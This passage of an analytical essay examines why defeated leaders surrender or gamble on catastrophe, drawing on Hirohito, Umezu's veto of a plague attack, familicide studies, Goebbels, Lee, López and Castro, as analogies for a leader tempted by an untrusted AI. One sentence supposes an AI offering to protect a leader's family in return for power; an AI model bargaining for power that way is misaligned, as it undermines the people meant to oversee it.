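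On 8 June 1945 a conference in the emperor's presence adopted a policy of fighting to the end. The wording came partly from the army, and Shoji describes the policy as a major disappointment for those who wanted peace. But the cabinet had inserted a clause that defined Japan's war aim as preserving the national polity and defending the homeland. Earlier aims, such as an East Asian bloc under Japanese leadership, had disappeared. Japan could therefore stop fighting if the national polity was safe. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki later said that the clause allowed the first steps towards ending the war, and his cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, recalled that the cabinet took it the same way.

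The army agreed to the narrower aim but concluded that Japan should fight on. An aide to Army Minister Korechika Anami wrote that one victorious battle on the home islands was the best way to preserve the national polity. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo wanted to secure it by negotiation before the Americans landed. The two sides disagreed about whether the enemy would leave the polity alone. In terms of the simple model, the army was willing to gamble because it was devoted to the polity and thought defeat would be far worse for it than a successful last battle.

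Shoji contrasts this with Germany, where Hitler was fighting for the survival of a race and an ideology and could accept only victory or destruction. Shoji also gives less flattering reasons for the difference. Japan's peace faction included former prime ministers, admirals and some army officers, while many of Hitler's German opponents were in exile. The Americans also dreaded invading Japan, an island, so they had a reason to offer it concessions, and they offered Germany none.

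### Hirohito's decision

Hirohito's wishes during the spring are unclear. On 30 April he told Togo that he hoped for an early end to the war, but nine days later he passed on orders to prepare for the battle of the home islands. He then received a series of bad reports. General Yoshijiro Umezu, chief of the Army General Staff, told him on 9 June that the army in Manchuria had ammunition for only one battle, and Hirohito reasoned that the forces at home were even worse equipped. An admiral reported that the suicide boats were fitted with used car engines and had poorly trained crews. A prince told him that workers were making shovels from the iron of American bombs. On 20 June Hirohito asked Togo to end the war as quickly as possible.

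Hirohito did not offer to surrender. Bix points out that the government approached Moscow, which it knew it could not trust, instead of the countries it was fighting. He adds that Hirohito showed no determination to end the war throughout June and well into July, while American bombing of civilians was at its height. By July, bombs had wholly or partly destroyed 64 cities. When the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, calling on Japan to surrender or face destruction, the government rejected it. Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, a moderate, told his secretary that there was no need to rush.

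The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan between the two bombings. At a meeting that ran into the early hours of 10 August, Hirohito decided in favour of accepting the Potsdam Declaration. According to Shoji, he spoke mainly about the army's unfinished defences and asked how Japan could be passed on to future generations if all its people had to die. Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the Army General Staff, concluded in his diary that the emperor no longer trusted the military. Shoji thinks this loss of trust did more than any military argument to make the general staff give up, because the staff's whole case was a request for one more chance.

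Japan accepted the Potsdam Declaration on the understanding that it did not affect the emperor's powers as sovereign. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, replied that the authority of the emperor and the government would be "subject to the Supreme Commander of the Allied powers". The reply implied that the emperor would keep his throne but did not promise it. The government split over whether to accept, ask for clarification or fight on. Japan's minister in Sweden then cabled press reports that Washington had overridden Soviet objections to keeping the imperial system, and Suzuki told his cabinet that he saw no evil intent in the wording. Hirohito assured Anami that he had conclusive proof and was confident of preserving the national polity.

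The reply therefore meant that the throne might survive surrender, in which case another battle would gain little and destroy a great deal. Concern for the throne had been driving the army to fight on, but for anyone who believed the Americans, it became a reason to stop. The reply also improved Hirohito's own prospects. He had no guarantee against prison or execution, but ruin no longer seemed the most likely outcome, so by 14 August he may not have been a doomed leader.

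That day he told his ministers and commanders that fighting on would reduce the nation to ashes and that he could not bear to let his people suffer any longer. He added that "we can at least hope for reconstruction as long as some seeds remain". Unlike Hitler as Speer's letter describes him, he thought a defeated nation had a future worth protecting.

### Did the throne come first?

Bix argues that Hirohito's main motive for surrendering was to save a politically powerful monarchy with himself at its head, not compassion. In his account, Hirohito took the national polity to mean his own place on the throne as well as the dynasty. A Soviet occupation would surely have ended that monarchy, while the Potsdam terms offered a slim chance of keeping it. Soviet entry into the war therefore mattered more than the atomic bombs to the emperor and most of the military leaders, though the bombs gave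 them a face-saving excuse to surrender.

The timing supports Bix's account. Hirohito had known in June that the army could not defend the country, and his subjects' suffering was visible from then on. The change in August was a threat to the monarchy, followed by a sign that it might survive. He lost something by surrendering but risked losing everything by fighting on, so his final decision is poor evidence that he cared about anyone else. The weeks of delay are better evidence, and they suggest that he gave his people's lives some weight, though less than he gave the throne.

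Hirohito, his adviser Koichi Kido and Togo gave another explanation after the war, saying they had rejected the Potsdam terms because they feared a military coup. Bix thinks they were hiding their real motives, and all three had reason to shift blame onto the army. Kido also told American interrogators that the emperor had surrendered to save lives. But General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, never allowed anyone to question Hirohito himself, and Bix concedes that we may never know what the emperor was thinking. The remark about seeds is weaker evidence because Shoji takes it from Kainan Shimomura's postwar account of the surrender. Some of the complaints about unfinished defences come from Kido's diary, which is stronger evidence because it was written at the time.

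Hirohito gave a larger reason when he announced the surrender to the public. In the English version, "The World and Japan" Database's *Imperial Rescript, August 14, 1945* (1945), he mentioned the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb" and warned that continued fighting would lead to the end of the Japanese nation and "the total extinction of human civilization". A few paragraphs later, he told his subjects that he had been able to safeguard the structure of the imperial state.

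The first passage is weak evidence that Hirohito gave up the war for humanity's sake. Bix calls the rescript a masterpiece of propaganda, whose drafters avoided the words "surrender" and "defeat". Saving civilization was a more dignified reason to stop than running out of ammunition. In the remarks that Shoji quotes from the two August conferences, Hirohito worries about the Japanese and does not mention anyone else. He had told Prime Minister Hideki Tojo in February 1942 not to prolong the war needlessly "for the sake of humanity and peace", but Japan was winning then and the war went on. The bomb also belonged to the enemy, so Hirohito did not have to decide whether to use a weapon that he thought could end civilization.

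### Umezu and the plague attack

Umezu may have faced a decision more like that one. In December 1944 the navy's general staff proposed a biological attack on the American West Coast and planned it with Shiro Ishii. Ishii headed Unit 731, the army unit that developed germ weapons in Manchuria and killed prisoners in experiments. The plan, called Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night, was finished in late March 1945. Five giant submarines would each launch three aircraft to scatter plague-infected fleas over cities, beginning with San Diego.

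Umezu stopped the germ warfare plan. The explanation usually attributed to him is that germ warfare would turn the war between Japan and America into an "endless battle of humanity against bacteria", and that Japan would earn the derision of the world. Taken at face value, this is the closest precedent for a doomed leader refusing to use an untrusted AI. A commander on the losing side turned down a weapon because it might escape everyone's control and harm all of humanity, and because he cared how the world would judge Japan.

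The quotation is poorly sourced. Its usual source is Mark Felton's *The Devil's Doctors*, a history published decades after the war. The plan seems to have first become public in August 1977, when Yoshio Eno, a former navy captain who had worked on it, spoke to the newspaper *Sankei*. The words may come from that interview or from something older that Felton used, but they have not been traced to a document from 1945. Umezu had died in 1949, so he could not dispute them.

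Cox (2021) gives a less flattering account in the US Navy history *H-057-2*, writing that Umezu vetoed the plan partly because the navy did not yet have five of the submarines. He counts Umezu among the officers who wanted to fight to the last Japanese, and says Umezu became interested in the plan again in August, when it seemed that more submarines might be ready for an attack on 22 September. If Umezu had refused because plague might spread without end, extra submarines should not have changed his mind. But Cox cites no document for this account either, only a list of books and a website. According to The National Interest's *Japan Might Have Invented the Ultimate Way to Kill an Aircraft Carrier*, some sources credit Umezu's veto in March with ending the plan, while others credit the surrender.

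The shipbuilding record supports Cox on whether Japan had the means to carry out the plan. Only two of the submarines, I-400 and I-401, entered service. A third was finished in July as a tanker, and four days later bombs wrecked a fourth that was nearly complete. By August the navy had assigned the two in service to a suicide attack on American aircraft carriers. In March, Umezu could not have carried out the plan as written, whatever he thought of using plague, and he probably could not have done so in September either.

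He also had reason to doubt that the weapon would work. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, describes the army's earlier attempts in China. In October 1940, low-flying bombers dropped plague fleas on the city of Ningbo and caused an epidemic that killed 106 people, which Tsuneishi considers a military failure given the risk to the aircraft. A few months later, Ishii reported that starting an epidemic deliberately was harder than he had thought. In 1942 his unit spread cholera and other diseases during a campaign in Zhejiang province, and more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died after advancing into the contaminated area. After that, Tsuneishi writes, the general staff lost all confidence in germ weapons. Ishii had perfected a new flea bomb with a pottery casing by the end of 1944, so the staff may have changed its view. Still, a general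 who remembered Zhejiang had practical grounds for refusing. But an officer who had seen germs kill his own soldiers might also sincerely have come to think of them as an enemy of both sides.

Fear of retaliation is the best documented alternative explanation, though the documents concern earlier decisions. Yamada's lecture on Japan's balloon bombs, *風船爆弾作戦と本土決戦準備* (2024), describes how the army planned to float germ weapons across the Pacific. It first considered plague, which could not be used at the balloons' altitude, and then rinderpest, a cattle disease. After a successful test in May 1944, experts agreed that 20 tons of the virus could be used against America's cattle. A veterinary officer who attended the meeting recalled in 1990 that Tojo had vetoed the idea because the Americans might burn Japan's rice at harvest time. Field Marshal Shunroku Hata's diary is stronger evidence because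 he wrote it at the time. On 15 July 1944 he noted that headquarters had stopped his troops in China from using gas shells, to avoid giving the United States an excuse to use gas.

Umezu became chief of staff that same month and continued this policy. In October he ordered the launch of about 15,000 balloons carrying ordinary bombs and incendiaries against the United States. He was therefore willing to attack American civilians, and the balloons killed six people in Oregon. Based on Yamada's account, Umezu's veto the following March seems to have continued an existing policy.

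Fear of retaliation is not purely selfish. A burnt harvest would have starved Japanese families, and a leader who no longer cared about them would not have minded. But it would also have starved the army Umezu was counting on for the last battle, so the policy made sense on military grounds alone.

Umezu gave up very little by vetoing the plan, whichever reason he had. Fifteen small aircraft could not have saved Japan, and Cox doubts that the fleas would have spread disease far in American cities, where sanitation was better than in wartime China. So even a faint concern for others would have been enough to make him refuse. An AI system that might win the war would be much harder to turn down. Umezu was also only one of several men at the top, and in March he still expected a battle on the home islands that might force the Americans to offer better terms.

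After the surrender, Ishii apparently wanted to use germ weapons against the occupation forces, according to Kyodo News' *Unit 731 planned germ warfare against U.S. forces after end of war* (2006). On 26 August, two days before the first Americans arrived, he had instructions from General Umezu not to die in vain and from General Kawabe to wait calmly for the next opportunity. An attack could have won nothing by then, and it would have endangered the emperor, whose throne now depended on American goodwill. The two generals stopped it. In their reported words, they mention Ishii's life and the timing but not the danger to humanity.

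## Does concern for children and dynasty hold leaders back?

Hirohito gave up the war once he believed the imperial house might survive defeat. Few leaders have a throne to pass on, but many have children, and even people who care about no one else often care about their children. It is hard to measure how much this affects a leader's decisions, because parents differ from childless people in many other ways.

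### Legislators with sons to lose

*No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) studies votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The draft took young men but not young women, so a legislator with a 22-year-old son had something to lose from it that a legislator with a 22-year-old daughter did not. Chance alone decides whether a child is a son or a daughter.

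Legislators with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, while those with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son did so 63% of the time. After adjusting for the number of children and sons in each family, McGuirk and colleagues estimate that having a draft-age son lowered support, which averaged 58%, by 7 to 11 percentage points. That is a large effect for Congress, where members of the president's party were 11 points more likely to vote for conscription.

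The age limits provide a second test, because they varied from bill to bill. Among legislators with one son, support for the draft was about 19 points higher if the son was just over the upper limit than if he was just under it. A daughter's age made no such difference. Support among the same legislators also rose by nearly 13 points from the year before their youngest son became too old to serve to the year after.

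These fathers went back to supporting the draft, which they presumably would not have done if they had learned how badly it hurt families. The danger to other people's sons seems to have mattered much less to them than the danger to their own. Having a draft-age son also did not change how often they sided with well-known hawks on votes unrelated to the draft. Their concern was narrow, and it helped other families only because the same law threatened everyone's sons. Catastrophe is similar, since a leader could not protect their own children from it without protecting everyone else's.

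Conscription was popular during the First World War, and some of these legislators lost support because of their votes. Those with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win re-election. The danger to each son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, though he also risked injury and years lost to service. On the other hand, one vote among hundreds rarely decides anything, so a legislator could follow his feelings with little effect on the outcome. McGuirk and colleagues also estimate that if every legislator had had a draft-age son, 30 of the 88 roll-call votes that conscription's supporters won would have gone the other way.

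None of these legislators was a doomed leader. The policy they were voting on endangered their sons, so voting against it helped protect them. But defeat may endanger a doomed leader's son more than a gamble that might prevent it, and the leader's love for him is then a reason to gamble.

### Heirs and long horizons

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a king who expects his family to keep the throne, and cares about that, plans further ahead, which is good for his subjects. A ruler with only a few years left and no successor has little reason not to take what he can.

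In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) model how concern for a child's succession can make a ruler govern well. Each ruler governs for one period and has one child. Governing well takes effort, but the ruler would rather make that effort than see the child passed over. The people who choose the next ruler, such as a court, a party or an army, can therefore make the succession depend on the parent's performance. If the ruler expects this, the ruler governs well for the child's sake. The model also always has a second equilibrium, in which they judge the child only by popularity and the ruler makes no effort.

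Besley and Reynal-Querol tested the idea with data on 2,097 leaders who held power between 1874 and 2004, counting a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had been head of state. Hereditary leaders made up 6.4% of the total and stayed in office for 11.5 years on average, compared with 5 years for the rest. In countries with weak checks on the leader's power, economic growth averaged about 2% a year under hereditary leaders and 0.89% under others. Over 20 years, an economy would grow by 49% at the first rate and 19% at the second. Where the checks were strong, the difference was not significant, as we would expect if courts and parliaments already force leaders to govern well. Besley and Reynal-Querol report that the pattern holds across a range of statistical models.

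These figures do not show that heirs make rulers govern better. Dynasties are more likely to last in countries that are already stable and prosperous, and Besley and Reynal-Querol find that slow growth makes hereditary rule more likely to end. They also classify leaders by their ancestors, not their children, so they count a childless king as hereditary but not a self-made dictator who is grooming his son.

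Even if the heirs were responsible for the growth, that would be little reassurance about doomed leaders. In the model, the ruler governs well because the child may inherit. A ruler whose family will lose the throne whatever happens has no such incentive, and the model leaves out any love for a child who will live as a private citizen. If a gamble might still save the throne, having an heir is another reason to take it, because the child's reign is also at stake.

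Research on rulers' relatives and war is scarce. McGuirk and colleagues cite two studies of European monarchs. One, by Benzell and Cooke, finds that family ties between monarchs contributed to a decline in wars. If a king's cousin rules the enemy, caring about his relatives includes caring about someone on the enemy's side. Such ties don't always prevent war. The German emperor, the British king and the Russian empress were all grandchildren of Queen Victoria, yet their countries went to war in 1914. The other study, by Dube and Harish, finds that countries were more likely to be at war under queens than under kings.

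Neither finding concerns what rulers expected to happen to their children after a defeat. There seems to be no study of whether leaders with children or chosen heirs make concessions sooner than others, or leave office more peacefully. Researchers could not test this with Besley and Reynal-Querol's existing data, which cover leaders' parents, grandparents, spouses and several other relatives but not their children.

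### When the parents decide that the family is doomed

Joseph and Magda Goebbels took their six children into Hitler's bunker in Berlin in April 1945. On 1 May, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images, they poisoned the children and then killed themselves.

The English edition of *The Goebbels Diaries* includes the letters that both parents wrote on 28 April to Harald Quandt, Magda's son from her first marriage. Magda told him that the world after Hitler and National Socialism would not be worth living in, and that this was why she had brought the children to the bunker. They were "too good for the life that will come after us", she wrote, and God would understand if she released them from it. She also said that Hitler had offered the previous Sunday to help her escape, and that she had refused without hesitation. She had stayed against her husband's wishes.

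Magda's stated reason for killing her children is that the ideas she had lived by were dying. She does not mention any fear of what Soviet soldiers might do to them. She saw no future for the children because she could not imagine a good life without National Socialism, although millions of other German parents faced the same defeat and expected their children to live through it.

In the simple model, a parent like this has a negative *D*, because death seems better for the children than life after defeat. Once rescue is impossible, even slight concern for the children becomes a reason to take a gamble that could end in catastrophe, and the reason grows stronger with the concern. A leader who destroys everything after all hope has gone may therefore be acting out of a terrible kind of love, though it would look exactly like spite to an outsider.

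Magda's letter may not give her real motive, or all of it. She asked Harald to remember his parents with pride, so she had a reason to describe the killing as an act of love. She also told him to go on living, for Germany, which seems inconsistent with thinking the world was no longer worth living in. But a mother would hardly tell a son who was a prisoner of war, and whom she could not reach, that his life was worthless.

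Joseph's statements are even harder to explain as a judgment about the children's prospects. He wrote to his stepson Harald that Harald might be the only one left to continue the family tradition. The next day he added a note to Hitler's will explaining why he was disobeying an order to leave Berlin if its defence collapsed. He refused on behalf of his children too, claiming that they would agree with him if they were old enough to speak for themselves. He also wrote that his own life had no further value unless he could spend it in Hitler's service. Both notes suggest that he treated his children's lives as part of his own loyalty to Hitler.

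### What familicide research adds

Families without political power sometimes end the same way. Criminologists call the killing of a partner and one or more children familicide. In *Familicide* (1995), Wilson, Daly and Daniele found 109 such incidents in Canadian and British homicide archives. Men committed almost all of them, and half of these men also killed themselves. A 2019 review of 67 studies from 18 countries, also called *Familicide*, reports similar shares and finds that money troubles, relationship problems and mental illness were all common.

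Wilson and colleagues tentatively divided the killers into two types. As FPAmed's *Family Murderers* explains, the accusatory killer has a grievance against his wife and often a history of violence. The despondent killer expects disaster for himself and his family, and sees killing them and then himself as "the only way out". Goebbels fits the second description much better, since he had no wish to punish Magda.

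Studies of parents who kill their children and then themselves often classify the motive as altruistic, meaning the parent wanted to spare the child real or imagined suffering. *Neonaticide, infanticide, and filicide* summarises a study of 30 such parents, who killed 51 children between 1958 and 2002. Researchers classified most cases as altruistic and found evidence of depression in 57% and psychosis in 27%. In *Incomplete homicide-suicide in Hunan China from 2010 to 2019*, which covers killers who survived, the leading motive was "delirious altruism", and 33 of the killers in that group were mothers of young children. *A Retrospective Analysis of Familicide in Latium (Italy)* lists hopelessness and perceived family dishonour alongside perceived altruism.

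Not everyone accepts that these killings are altruistic. The killer is often dead, and in the study of 30 parents the researchers had to agree on a motive from coroners' files. *Familicide in Canada, 2010 to 2019* (Boyd, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most commonly documented trigger is a partner leaving or threatening to leave, and that the killer often wants revenge. It also describes the argument that a man who kills his family and himself is not protecting them, but cannot see them as separate from himself and feels entitled to decide whether they live.

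Their own data include both kinds. Half of the 26 cases involved a documented history of violence against the partner. In four, a separation or divorce was under way, and in another the man had just learned that his estranged partner was seeing someone new. But four others followed a bankruptcy, a lost job or a failed business. I think the men in this second group are more like the doomed leader, who also faces losing everything that gave him his standing, although a man can be both ruined and controlling.

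The dispute matters for predicting what a leader would do. A parent who kills out of mistaken pity might stop if convinced that the children could have decent lives, but that evidence would not sway a parent who cannot imagine the family existing without him. Joseph Goebbels, who spoke for his children without asking them, seems closer to the second kind of parent, while Magda's letter at least uses the language of pity.

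Familicide is also very rare. Boyd and colleagues' 26 cases made up less than 4% of the domestic homicides in their database, and almost no one who loses a job or a business kills their family. According to the review, few studies compare killers with the general population, which makes it hard to tell what raises the risk. This research can help explain how someone might kill the people they say they love, but we can't use it to estimate how many doomed leaders would do so.

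### Families that can outlive the leader

This evidence suggests that concern for family restrains leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that their family can survive their fall and that the gamble would endanger it more than defeat would.

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, faced the same defeat as Goebbels but treated his family very differently. Katrin Himmler and Michael Wildt, who edited his private letters, write that in April 1945 the chief of his personal staff drove to Bavaria to organise the escape of Himmler's wife and daughter, and of his mistress and their two children. Himmler was trying to negotiate with the western Allies at the time. Hitler found out on 28 April and removed him from all his offices.

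This fits the condition, since Himmler evidently thought that his children could live in a defeated Germany and he tried to end the war in the west. But he was also trying to save himself, and nothing suggests that he made the offer for his children's sake. Sending a staff officer to Bavaria required little of him. He did not negotiate his children's safety with anyone, because the plan was for them to flee.

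Hirohito is a better example, but he also expected to benefit. A clean test would need a leader who still expected prison or death, could have fought on, and gave up because the enemy promised to leave the children alone. Neither man fits that description, so whether such promises work remains largely a matter of reasoning.

The simple model gives a rough idea of how much a promise might achieve. The gamble is the same as before, with a 20% chance of rescue and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The leader's family scores 4 points if it is safe, 0 if the victors take revenge on it, and minus 10 in a catastrophe.

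| What the enemy promises | Family's score if the leader settles | Family's score if the leader gambles and loses the war | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To spare the family in any case | 4 | 4 | about 0.14 |
| To spare the family only if the leader settles | 4 | 0 | about 0.05 |

A promise to spare the family in any case removes the leader's need to gamble to save it, while the danger of catastrophe remains a reason not to gamble. Without that danger, the family would be safe whatever the leader did, so it would not affect the decision. A promise to spare the family only if the leader does not gamble lowers the threshold most, because gambling then risks the family's safety even in an ordinary defeat.

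But the leader has to believe the promise, and the enemy has much less reason to keep it once the leader has surrendered. A leader would have the same difficulty with an AI that offered to protect the family in return for power. The conditional promise has another problem, because it includes a threat to harm children for what their parent did. An enemy who would carry out that threat is hard to trust with the children, and one decent enough to be trusted with them would probably not carry it out.

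## Does devotion to a nation or cause restrain leaders or drive them on?

A nation usually outlives its defeated leader, and its people will need farms, bridges and clean water whoever governs them. A patriot therefore has a reason to stop fighting while there is something left to rebuild. A cause can be more fragile, because a creed or a form of government may end with surrender. A leader who thinks the nation will die with the cause, or is worthless without it, has no reason to spare the nation by surrendering.

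Hitler reportedly believed that Germany would not survive defeat, while Japan's leaders were able to surrender in 1945 partly because they came to believe that the national polity might survive. People on the same side can disagree about what would survive defeat, as Confederates did in the last days of the American Civil War.

### Lee refuses a guerrilla war

By April 1865 the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that had tried to secede from the United States, had all but lost the war. Union troops had nearly surrounded its best-known army, under General Robert E. Lee, at Appomattox, Virginia. On the morning of 9 April the artillery commander Edward Porter Alexander urged Lee to order his men to scatter into the woods with their weapons. They could join another Confederate army in North Carolina or report to their state governors. According to Emerging Civil War's *Stacking Arms "What Ifs?"*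 (2025), Alexander thought two-thirds of them would get away. He hoped that delay might bring foreign recognition or exhaust the North.

Lee refused. Men without rations or discipline would have to rob to live, he said, and Union cavalry would chase them across the country, bringing fresh destruction. He thought the country would take years to recover. Some of his officers had already reached the same conclusion. Emerging Civil War's *Lee and Guerrilla Warfare* (2017) quotes General John Brown Gordon, who heard that a council of officers had dropped a similar plan two days earlier. The officers thought it would be dreadful for an already impoverished people, and that many of the men would never reach the rallying point.

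They had good reason to be afraid. John Mosby's Confederate raiders probably numbered only 300 to 400 men in early 1865. But by August 1864 their attacks behind Union lines had so frustrated General Ulysses S. Grant, the Union commander, that he advised a subordinate to imprison the raiders' families and hang without trial any raiders he caught. Both sides then hanged prisoners, and Union troops burned barns and mills to cut off the raiders' supplies. Alexander's plan could have brought the same treatment to much of the South.

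Lee therefore looks like the patriot who spares what can be rebuilt, but he gave up little by refusing the plan. He told Alexander that younger men might take to the woods, but that he would surrender and take the consequences. The plan would not have saved him, and he saw almost no chance that it would save the Confederacy. The simple model predicts that a leader in that position will refuse if he cares about the country at all.

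Lee's letter *Robert E. Lee to Jefferson Davis, April 20th, 1865* supports this reading. Eleven days after surrendering, he warned the Confederate president that partisan war would bring suffering and devastation, and added that he saw "no prospect by that means of achieving a separate independence". Because he gave both reasons, we can't tell whether he would have accepted the devastation for a good chance of winning. He had already fought for four years despite terrible losses, which suggests that he might have.

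The letter is stronger evidence than Alexander's account, which comes from memoirs written long afterwards. It also shows how little Lee had left to fight with. He reported only 7,892 effective infantry on the day of the surrender, although 26,018 officers and men had surrendered by 12 April as stragglers came in. Lee had also long disliked partisans, whom he regarded as marauders who preyed on Confederate civilians. When Alexander spoke to him, Lee was minutes from leaving for a meeting he had requested with Grant, so there was hardly time to organise an escape.

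Jefferson Davis served the same cause and wanted to continue. On 5 April he had called for further resistance, and he later ordered General Joseph Johnston to keep his army in the field. Johnston disobeyed him and surrendered nearly 90,000 men at the end of April. Some soldiers wanted to fight on, and thousands had slipped away to Lynchburg on the day Lee surrendered. But General Thomas Rosser, who tried to rally them, had only about 500 men by late April. Most went home, and many asked the Union army for the paroles that protected Lee's men from punishment. Davis could not keep the war going for long without followers who shared his devotion to the cause.

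Surrender did not require the South to abandon everything it had fought for. During Reconstruction, when federal troops occupied the region after the war, armed white Southerners wore down the North's willingness to continue the occupation. Lee could not have known in April 1865 how that would turn out, but it shows why sparing a nation and giving up a cause can be harder to tell apart in practice than in theory.

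### What threats reveal

Lee was much less cautious in what he told the Union. On 10 April he warned Grant that the South was a big country and that the Union might have to march over it three or four times before the war entirely ended. About two weeks after the surrender, he told a *New York Herald* reporter that the South could prolong the struggle indefinitely if the government chose revenge. He added that a people facing destruction would sell their lives as dearly as possible. The reporter took no notes, so the wording is uncertain, but the message was very different from what Lee had written to Davis on 20 April.

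The difference makes sense if Lee wanted lenient terms. A leader can benefit from a threat he doesn't intend to carry out, provided that the enemy believes it. A leader who would carry it out has the same reason to make it, so outsiders learn little from the threat about whether he means it. A desperate leader also has more reason than most to exaggerate.

The same caution applies to leaders with nuclear weapons. They deter attacks by persuading enemies that they would retaliate even at a terrible cost, so saying publicly that the nation matters more than anything else helps them whether or not they mean it. The Moscow Times' *Putin Talks about Being a Villain, Annexing Crimea and Trusting Women* (2018) summarises interviews in which President Vladimir Putin responded to being called a global villain. He said that the interest of Russia and its people was his "guiding light", and that if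 he felt he was going in the right direction he didn't care about anything else.

Putin was not facing ruin when he gave the interviews, which were meant for state television. His answer might be sincere, but he had reason to impress both Russian viewers and foreign governments. It is very weak evidence of whether he would spare other countries, or even Russia, if he expected to fall.

A leader who repeats a threat may feel bound by it, and may give officers standing orders that make it easier to carry out. But private advice to an ally is usually better evidence of a leader's intentions. It cannot frighten an enemy who never sees it, although the leader may still be trying to influence the ally.

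### López and the ruin of Paraguay

Francisco Solano López, president of Paraguay, kept fighting Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870) after his country was in ruins. He was still leading the remains of his army when Brazilian troops killed him in 1870.

Historians disagree about how many Paraguayans died in the Paraguayan War. Whigham and Potthast (1999), in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, analysed a newly discovered 1870 census and concluded that the old stories of a steep loss were basically correct. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations About "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, explains that the census counted 116,351 people and that Whigham and Potthast added 25,000 to 50,000 for villages that had not reported, giving a population of 141,351 to 166,351. They concluded that Paraguay had lost 60% to 69% of its people,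 which implies a pre-war population of around 420,000 to 450,000.

In *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, Reber replies that the census raises more questions than it settles. She had earlier put the population loss at only 8.7% to 18.5%. Kleinpenning doubts that officials could count people reliably in a country so disorganised by war, and prefers a census from January 1873 that found 221,079 people. If the prewar population was in the range implied by Whigham and Potthast's figures, that count would mean a fall of about half. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the people counted in 1873 could have been born or come back after the war. In *Refining the Numbers*, Whigham and Potthast told their critics that they had never meant to offer the final word.

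The dispute affects what we can conclude about López. If Reber's earlier estimate is right, Paraguay's losses were heavy but closer to those of other countries that fought long wars. If half or more of the population disappeared, he kept fighting through a disaster that would have given any leader who cared about the people a strong reason to stop. We can't tell from these totals how many people had already died before the war became hopeless, or how many had fled.

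López's motive for fighting on is unclear. The allies were fighting to remove him, so continuing the war was also a way to keep power and perhaps to stay alive. He may have believed that Brazil and Argentina, both much larger than Paraguay, meant to destroy it as a country, so he could have seen surrender as the end of the nation. A patriot with that belief and a selfish president would both have fought on. The scale of the loss makes it less likely that he both cared much about ordinary Paraguayans and thought they would be all right under the allies.

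### Castro asks for a nuclear strike

Fidel Castro's letter of 26 October 1962 to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, is unusually good evidence of what a leader might want when he expects his country to disappear. The United States had discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and had imposed a naval blockade, and Castro, Cuba's leader, thought an American attack was coming. He spent the night writing the letter with the help of the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev. In a cable held by the University of Maryland Digital Archive, Alekseev reported that Castro dictated it dozens of times before settling on the text.

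In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, Castro predicted an attack within 24 to 72 hours, more likely by air strikes than by invasion. But if the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said such an invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, "however harsh and terrible the solution".

Alekseev found the phrasing hard to follow and asked whether Castro meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. According to *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018), Castro replied that he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth". He thought an attack was 95 percent likely. In the letter, however, he asked for a strike only after an invasion, which he considered the less likely kind of attack.

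The nuclear strike Castro requested could not have saved him, and he did not expect it to save Cuba. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he said that an invasion would have led to nuclear war and that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. A leader who cares about others should refuse a destructive act that can no longer save anything, so his request looks at first like spite.

Castro's beliefs suggest another explanation. He thought an invasion would bring nuclear war anyway, so a Soviet first strike would determine only which side was hit first. In the letter, he argued that it should not be the Soviet Union. He was asking his ally to protect itself, and perhaps the wider communist cause, when he thought nothing could protect Cuba. He also understood how far the destruction would spread. dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis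 of 1962* quotes him as saying that Cubans had always thought a nuclear war would include the whole world.

Blight and Lang, who organised the Havana conference, emphasise martyrdom instead. They argue that Cubans had inherited a code that forbade surrender or compromise, and that Castro wanted to turn a meaningless slaughter into a sacrifice that would also destroy the United States. They consider him rational, given what he believed. In his letter, Castro says that Cubans would resist heroically, but he justifies a strike as self-defence. The martyrdom explanation draws less on the letter than on what Castro and his colleagues said thirty years later, when they had a proud national story to tell.

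Castro was right about some of the danger. According to Blight and Lang, the Soviets had 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba, while American intelligence thought the warheads had probably never arrived. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the short-range weapons among them had yields of 6 to 12 kilotons, and the larger of these were only slightly smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. Invading American troops could easily have faced nuclear weapons on the beaches. But Castro was wrong to think the crisis was almost beyond settlement. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that when he wrote, he did not know Khrushchev had secretly suggested to President Kennedy that the Soviets might remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade.

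### The same cause, a different conclusion

Khrushchev, who belonged to the same cause, rejected the proposal. In his reply of 30 October, published in a collection of their letters, *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 2015), he wrote that a nuclear strike would start a world war in which Cuba would burn first and the Soviet Union and the whole socialist bloc would also suffer greatly. He wrote that communists struggled against imperialism "not in order to die" but to lose as little as possible and win more later.

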